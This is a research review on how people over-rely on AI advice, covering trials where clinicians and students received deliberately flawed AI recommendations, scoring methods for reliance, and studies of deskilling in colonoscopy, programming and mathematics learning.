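Radiology provides some of the most striking numbers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose study Romeo and Conti also review, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

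| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, which here meant accepting a risk category that was too high. Omission errors were similar in all groups. In Skitka's experiments, omission errors occurred when the aid gave no alert, but this system suggested a category for every mammogram, so an omission error presumably meant accepting one that was too low. If so, both errors involved following wrong advice. The study can't show what radiologists miss when a system gives no advice.

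These figures also don't isolate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong advice with right advice. Part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read in any case. A fair estimate would need the same or similar radiologists to read the same images unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, so wrong advice can be worse than no advice.

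Unlike with these systems, a doctor using a chatbot can choose whether to ask for advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

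Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed recommendations also named the correct diagnosis first in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

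Averaging over all six cases understates the effect in the three cases with planted errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the adjusted differences in the flawed cases would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice would be larger still. Even so, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases, so most of the time they either resisted the error or never saw it.

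The trial report attributes the difference to automation bias, but the trial measured accuracy, and its control group had good advice rather than none. A physician would get the same score if she skipped her own analysis, if she analyzed the case carefully but found the chatbot's argument more convincing, or if she rejected the planted diagnosis and picked another wrong one. Training evidently did not make the physicians immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

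Some researchers suspect that chatbots make automation bias worse because their answers are so fluent. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. There is better evidence that timing matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, and in which explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Several experiments in Romeo and Conti's review had similar results. A person's score for automation bias therefore depends partly on when the experimenter, or the hospital's software, shows the AI's output.

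Doctors in these experiments also have less to do than doctors at work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, not a consultation in progress. If missed failures depend on competing tasks as much as the aviation experiments suggest, a doctor who is listening to a patient, taking notes and reading a chatbot's suggestions could miss errors that she would catch in a written case.

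## Measuring over-reliance from decisions

To find out whether someone deferred to wrong advice or would have made the same mistake alone, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice. For example, a radiologist says whether a scan shows a tumour, sees the AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people use each other's advice. It is now standard in research on AI advice, and 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use some version of it.

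### The basic scores

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's / all answers |
| Switch fraction | answers switched to match the AI's / cases where the first answer differed from the AI's |
| Weight of advice | distance from first answer to final answer / distance from first answer to advice |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong final answers after wrong advice / all cases of wrong advice |
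| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong |

The first three measure reliance, but not whether it was a mistake. The agreement fraction even counts cases in which the radiologist and the system would have agreed anyway. The switch fraction leaves those out, and weight of advice does a similar job for numerical answers. A radiologist who measures a tumour at 20 mm, sees that the system says 30 mm and settles on 25 mm has a weight of advice of .5. Whether she should have moved depends on the tumour's true size. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this formula upside down.)

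The over-reliance rate accounts for correctness but not for the first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the last two measures, which account for both, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They report the two measures together because a person can be good at resisting wrong advice but bad at accepting right advice, or the reverse.

### Eight outcomes and three ways to score them

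If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis compare three ways of labelling them. Of the 22 papers they review, ten use the traditional view, ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use the dominance view, which labels outcomes by whether the technology's influence on a person helps or harms.

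| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
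| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The appropriateness view leaves out the four outcomes in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. Leaving these outcomes out is reasonable, but it hides one kind of harm. If a radiologist and the system both miss a tumour, the system's agreement may stop her from looking again.

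The scheme also works less well when there are more than two possible answers. Someone might replace her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI. She has clearly followed bad advice, but the case goes in the top row and is not counted under the appropriateness view. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) would count it, because their definition in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* includes taking advice that worsens an answer or fails to improve it.

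The dominance view uses "over-reliance" in an unusual way. Its "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake on the AI's advice, which most researchers would call appropriate. It summarises a person's or group's decisions in two odds ratios, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*:

automation bias = [a / (N − a)] ÷ [b / (N − b)]

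algorithmic aversion = [c / (N − c)] ÷ [d / (N − d)]

N is the number of cases. When the advice is wrong, a is the number of right answers that people abandon and b the number they keep. When the advice is right, c is the number of wrong answers they keep and d the number they correct. A value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. This "automation bias" is narrower than the one in the aviation experiments because it leaves out events that people missed for lack of an alert from the system.

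### Two radiologists with the same score

Suppose that a system is wrong on 20 scans, and that two radiologists each give a wrong final answer on 10 of them. On the traditional view, both have an over-reliance rate of 50%. Their first answers look quite different:

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 15 | 10 |
| Right answers kept | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers abandoned | 5 | 0 |
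| Wrong from the start | 5 | 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | .67 | 1.0 |

The first radiologist gave up five correct readings when the system disagreed with her. The second never did this, and all her errors were mistakes she had already made alone. The traditional measure gives both the same score, so it confounds over-reliance with ability. The first radiologist might need help standing by her own judgement, while the second needs to get better at reading scans. The traditional score doesn't measure deference, but it is accurate if a hospital only wants to know how many of the system's errors get past each radiologist, which is 10 for both.

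A radiologist who never looked at the advice would also score 1.0 on relative self-reliance, so a perfect score may reflect stubbornness. Her relative AI reliance would be zero, so the two measures need to be read together. Bo, Wan and Anderson combine them into one ratio, the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of giving in to wrong advice. This ratio is undefined for the second radiologist because she never gave in.

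Relative self-reliance also doesn't fully remove the effect of ability, because it scores the two radiologists on different scans. The second may have been right at first only on the ten easiest scans. The first may have kept her correct answers on those ten but abandoned them on five harder scans, where she was right but unsure. The second misread those five at first, so they don't count in the second's score. In that case, the first radiologist scores lower because she reads scans better, and she may be no more deferential than her colleague. A fairer comparison would use only the scans that both read correctly at first.

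The choice of denominator also affects the score. The first radiologist has an over-reliance rate of 50% on the traditional view, but she abandoned only 33% of her right answers. A third formula, in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, divides the abandoned right answers by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. If the AI was right in 20 of the disagreements, her score would be 5/35, or 14%. A paper could report any of these three figures as her "over-reliance".

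### Knowing when to follow the advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI also judged each review and was wrong about eight of them. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw which words had influenced it.

Without the highlighted words, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. In other words, when people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28.1% of the time if it was wrong and 29.6% of the time if it was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice and rely on themselves. But people mostly kept their first answers, almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests otherwise. Signal detection measures would have shown this clearly, because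 they separate willingness to switch from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

With the highlighted words, people switched 30.6% of the time when the advice was wrong and 38.9% when it was right, so they seem to have had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not simply switching more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But their test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for that change of roughly −10 to +5 percentage points, so a fall as large as the 9-point rise in relative AI reliance is still possible.

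A single overall score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement must have come from cases in which the AI was right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

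Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, because a person deciding whether to follow it doesn't yet know. If a system is right in 90% of the cases where she disagrees with it and she can't tell which ones, her best policy is to follow it every time, although she then accepts all of its wrong advice and has an over-reliance rate of 100%. Conventional scoring can also give contradictory results. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, but their errors often come from accepting its mistakes, which counts as relying on it too much.

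They define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree. Over-reliance then means following it more often than an ideal decision-maker would with the same information. They split the cost of poor decisions into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

B is the person's actual score, and R is the score of an ideal decision-maker. Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does. R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own first answer, whichever is higher.

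Suppose a radiologist and the system disagree on 100 scans, and the system is right on 60. Always following the system gives an R₀ of 60. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker would follow it on 60 scans and get 80 right. The radiologist follows it on 70 and gets 62 right, while the best possible score when following it on 70 is 78. Her reliance loss is (80 − 78)/20 = .10, and her discrimination loss is (78 − 62)/20 = .80. She accepts 24 of the system's 40 errors, so her over-reliance rate by the traditional measure is 60%. But telling her to trust the system less would improve her score only slightly, because most of her loss comes from following it on the wrong scans.

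Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original paper suggested that explanations had not helped because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The method requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard to get when every case is different. Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as if they were predictable. They report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

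### How the experiment affects the score

How much people should rely on an AI depends on its accuracy, which experimenters often choose. The hotel-review model was right 86% of the time in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on only half of them, and they did not tell participants its accuracy. In another hotel-review experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was so much better than the participants that their own judgement could add almost nothing. The same over-reliance rate would mean poor judgement in the first experiment and a reasonable policy in the second.

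Harder tasks raise the traditional over-reliance score even if people are no more inclined to defer. For example, suppose that when the advice is wrong, a person abandons 20% of her right answers and never corrects a mistake that the AI shares. On easy cases, where she is right at first 90% of the time, her score is 28% (10% from shared mistakes and 18% from abandoned right answers). On hard cases, where she is right at first half the time, it is 60% (50% and 10%). Raees and Papangelis found that studies often don't relate their measures to task difficulty. They suggest giving similar people tasks of different difficulty to see whether the measures produce similar results.

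Relative measures correct for some of this, but they use only a few of each person's answers. In the hotel-review experiment, people were right at first about 55% of the time, so each had only four or five right answers that wrong advice could overturn. One changed answer would move a person's relative self-reliance by 20 to 25 percentage points. The standard error of about 3 points for a group of 100 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 21 points. Chance therefore accounts for about half of the variance in scores, and their reliability is only about .5. That may be good enough to compare two groups, but not to decide whether a particular person over-relies.

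Other designs provide even less information. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave people two batches of six logic questions to test whether a tutorial changed their reliance on the AI. The AI was wrong on two questions in each batch, so relative self-reliance per batch could only be 0, .5 or 1. It was undefined for anyone who got both of those questions wrong at first.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. It makes people think about the case before they see the advice, as do the "cognitive forcing" techniques designers use to reduce over-reliance. People may also be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. The evidence is mixed. The research on clinicians described earlier found more deference when the AI's suggestion came first. But in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested,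 Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it with the question. Guo and colleagues question that conclusion because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups.

Researchers can avoid this problem by having the same people judge the cases without AI in one session and with it in another, or by comparing separate groups with and without AI. Comparing groups gives an estimate of deference for a group but not for any one person.

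Most of the evidence also comes from people with no professional stake in the task. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and about a third of the papers used a simulated AI system. A first answer means little if it is close to a guess, because someone who keeps a guess isn't exercising a skill that the AI might have displaced. On the hotel reviews, first answers were 55% correct, barely better than chance. A radiologist's first reading draws on much more knowledge, so her reasons for keeping or abandoning it may be quite different.

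### Writing and other open-ended work

All of these formulas need separate answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. A person writing a report with a chatbot may ask for an outline, reject half of it, draft two paragraphs, have them rephrased and then change her argument. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there is no single moment at which she accepts or rejects advice, and no clear line between her contribution and the chatbot's. She might keep the chatbot's structure but not its facts. Even when there are only two options, a chatbot may argue for both, and a person can accept an argument it makes without following its recommendation.

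They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, how its influence builds up from turn to turn, and whether people check its sources. Surviving text shows reliance but not necessarily over-reliance, because people can keep a paragraph because it is good. For tasks with no right answer, they propose judging by outcomes, so that over-reliance means relying on the AI and not achieving what one wanted. This definition makes the score depend partly on luck. It would count someone as over-reliant for following careful advice and being unlucky, and would miss someone who followed terrible advice without reading it but still got what they wanted.

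People who use AI to learn may not form a first answer before consulting it. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used ChatGPT for university quizzes. They coded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. The second code is a useful addition because a true but irrelevant reply doesn't help the student. But without a first answer, these codes can't show whether a student who followed a wrong reply would have got the question right alone.

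Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, created a standard of correctness by planting errors. They recruited 77 people at two universities for three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Ranking:** participants put 15 items in order of importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with a chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a plausible but wrong order. The over-reliance score was how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it, rescaled to run from the lowest participant to the highest.
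- **Summarising:** participants summarised a 700-word scientific article. The score was the share of 11 altered details that ended up in the summary.
- **Planning:** participants planned a trip to Copenhagen. The score was the share of 20 false claims, such as wrong admission prices, that ended up in the plan.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences. Of the 154 groups it found, they kept 54 whose over-reliance scores held up in data set aside for testing, and 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. They describe five patterns:

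| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Planning | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summarising, planning | Not found | Scrolled through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
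| Moving around the page | Summarising | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place, then copied or pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | Stopped, wrote and rewrote a question, then accepted the reply | Not found |

The last pattern involved only nine people, who seem to have suspected that the chatbot was wrong. Questions in this group included "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Their final rankings alone would not distinguish them from people who copied the chatbot's order without reading it. But noticing a problem and then giving way is closer to the strong form of automation bias than to inattention. However, Liu and colleagues had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, and a chatbot without that instruction might not have persuaded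 these participants.

These patterns are not yet a measure of over-reliance. Each window of behaviour is labelled with the person's score for the whole task, so a paragraph pasted in a "high over-reliance" window may have contained no planted error. Only the ranking task compares people with their own performance without AI. In the other two tasks, a short summary or sparse plan has less room for errors, and someone may keep a false detail because they read poorly. Four of the five patterns come from a single task, so they don't show that the same people over-rely in all three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from behaviour.

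## Tests of skill with the AI taken away

To learn whether people have lost an ability because of AI, researchers have to test them without it. People who have recently used AI often do worse on such tests than people who haven't. But in most of these studies, the AI users were learning something new or had used the AI for less than an hour, so their lower scores are rarely evidence of deskilling.

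### What a test of deskilling needs

Suppose a radiologist who has used an AI system for six years reads 50 scans without it and misses nine tumours. To conclude that she has lost skill, a researcher needs her earlier results and a comparison group of radiologists who worked without AI over the same six years. If their results got worse too, the cause could be harder scans or a heavier workload.

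One test isn't enough either. Anyone's first day without a familiar tool is awkward, and if her results recover within a week, without retraining, she probably hadn't lost much skill. A low score without the tool has at least four possible explanations:

| Reason for a low unaided score | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | She once scored higher, and paying her for correct answers doesn't restore her score |
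| Skill never acquired | She never scored higher without the tool |
| Less effort | Her score recovers when correct answers earn money |
| Disrupted routine | Her score recovers after a few sessions, without retraining |

Effort can matter a great deal, as Shaw and Nave found when payment and feedback improved people's accuracy even on puzzles without AI.

Researchers also have to ensure that people don't use AI during the test, which is hard to do. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran pilot studies with online workers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment on programmers. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite strict warnings, some of them during the final quiz. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a platform where they could record people's screens.

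These demands help explain why good evidence is scarce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can show whether people are gaining skill, but only on a small scale.

### Learners who did worse

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that Park and colleagues cite as evidence that hints are safer than answers. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without notes, textbooks or AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT; another had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave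 hints rather than answers; and the control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students who used GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and largely avoided the harm on the exam. However, Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, notes that GPT Tutor didn't significantly improve exam scores. Practice scores alone would have made both tools look very successful.

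The exam result shows that the GPT Base group learned less than the control group, not that they lost skill they already had. If everyone could solve 30% of the problems before practising, and afterwards the control group could solve 60% and the GPT Base group 50%, the GPT Base group would score 17% lower even though all the students had improved. The exam also came straight after practice, so it can't show how long the gap lasted. Because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its teacher input, the experiment can't show which of these protected the students.

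Shen and Tamkin's main experiment also studied learners. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the concepts.

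The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where the research took place, reports averages of 50% and 67%, but its chart shows the control group at about 65%.) Because the sample was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, so on average these programmers learned less without saving much time.

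The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which should worry anyone who expects programmers to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI learned from their own mistakes, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks and the AI group ran into one. None of the participants could debug Trio code before the experiment, so the gap doesn't show that any of them lost that ability.

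### Learners who kept their gains

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote at the second session, again without AI, were also 0.24 standard deviations better.

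Both experiments offered people a chatbot based on GPT-4o and set a 35-minute limit, but had opposite results. One likely reason is that the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone $150. People who want to learn have more reason to ask the chatbot for explanations than people in a hurry, who have a reason to ask for the answer. The subject may matter too, because a chatbot can explain what carbon capture is, but people may need to make errors themselves to learn debugging. An experiment that varied only the instructions could separate these explanations.

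Evidence from real work is also encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whose study Tsipursky describes, followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down unexpectedly, agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before it was introduced.

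The outages are a good natural test because they removed the AI without warning, and the company had records of each agent's earlier work. But the outages weren't randomly assigned, and new agents get faster with experience, so the estimate of the lasting benefit depends on how well the researchers accounted for ordinary learning. An agent can also become faster without getting better at noticing bad suggestions. The result is mainly evidence that novices can learn from AI, and it doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most skilled agents' conversations got slightly worse with the assistant.

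Experienced workers sometimes benefit more than novices. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps lawyers can learn from a draft only if they can already judge its quality, whereas support agents soon find out from the customer whether a reply worked.

### Giving up after ten minutes

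*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each experiment, some participants solved problems with access to GPT-5. It already had the correct solution to each problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

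The table shows results for the final three problems, with the AI group's figure first. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Solved, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% vs 74% | 20% vs 11% | 71% vs 83% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% | 79% vs 83% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% | 83% vs 90% |

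The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group, probably including many of the weakest people in the control group. Liu, Christian and colleagues recognised the problem and used a pretest without AI in the second experiment. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

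A gap of 6 points after so little AI use is still surprising, but it can't be deskilling, because adults who learned fractions at school don't forget them in ten minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them, so working alone feels like more effort. The higher skip rates in the first and third experiments support this. But giving up is not the whole explanation, because in all three experiments the AI group also solved fewer of the problems they attempted. If people mainly skip the problems they find hardest, those who skip more should do better on the rest.

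Another likely cause is a difference in practice. By the final problems, people in the control group of the second experiment had worked through 11 fraction problems themselves and seen the solution to each one they got wrong. Many people in the AI group had copied the answers, so they had done less to refresh their skills. Losing the AI may also have annoyed or distracted the AI group. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it, but the sidebar contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it.

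Paying people for correct answers on the final problems would help show how much of the gap is due to effort. Testing them again the next day would show whether the gap lasts, which Liu, Christian and colleagues say they don't know.

### Experienced doctors

The most widely cited evidence that AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

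The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

The study has a baseline and measures unaided work on real patients, but it has no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, more of them were men,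 and the mix of reasons for referral was different.

After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could not adjust for the reason for referral, which was unknown for more than a third of patients, or for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which was not recorded. A doctor who hurries through a longer list of patients will miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.

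Results on the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or fewer of the new patients had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

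The fall also differed greatly between male and female doctors. Detection fell by 2.9 points among the 14 men, which could easily be chance, and by 15.1 points among the five women, who account for about two-thirds of the total shortfall. The women had started with an unusually high rate of 37.5%, and afterwards both groups were at 22.4%. Some of the fall may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers raise this possibility for the clinics with the highest initial rates.

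*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm, not adenomas, so the levels in the table can't be compared between countries. For Poland, the last two columns of the table cover the same three months.

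| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a decline as large as the one among the Polish doctors, whose odds ratio was 0.69. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If detection recovers without retraining once the AI is gone, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation, that doctors may become "less motivated, less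 focused, and less responsible" without AI, also describes reduced effort.

However, the Norwegian trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it could have missed a real loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but they were on average 17 months further into the study by the final phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also did not fall after AI was introduced.

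Three months may be too short for experts to lose much skill. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks more like true deskilling than anything in the AI experiments, but one group of accountants can't show how common deskilling is, or whether AI would have the same effect.

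### Does heavier reliance predict a larger loss?

If over-reliance leads to deskilling, the people who rely most on AI should lose the most skill. Several of these studies compared people who used AI in different ways, but participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In Liu, Christian and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%. The few participants who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, although they had worked without it much as the control group had. They must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly. The people who asked for answers could likewise have been less able or less motivated, so asking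 for answers may not explain the 12-point gap between them and the control group.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate. The AI group as a whole scored 6 points lower than the control group. If the AI harmed only the people who asked for answers, it lowered their scores by about 10 points on average (6/0.61). If it harmed everyone who used it equally, it lowered their scores by about 7 points (6/0.88). So using the AI probably lowered people's scores, but the experiment can't establish that asking for answers was worse than asking for hints.

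Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
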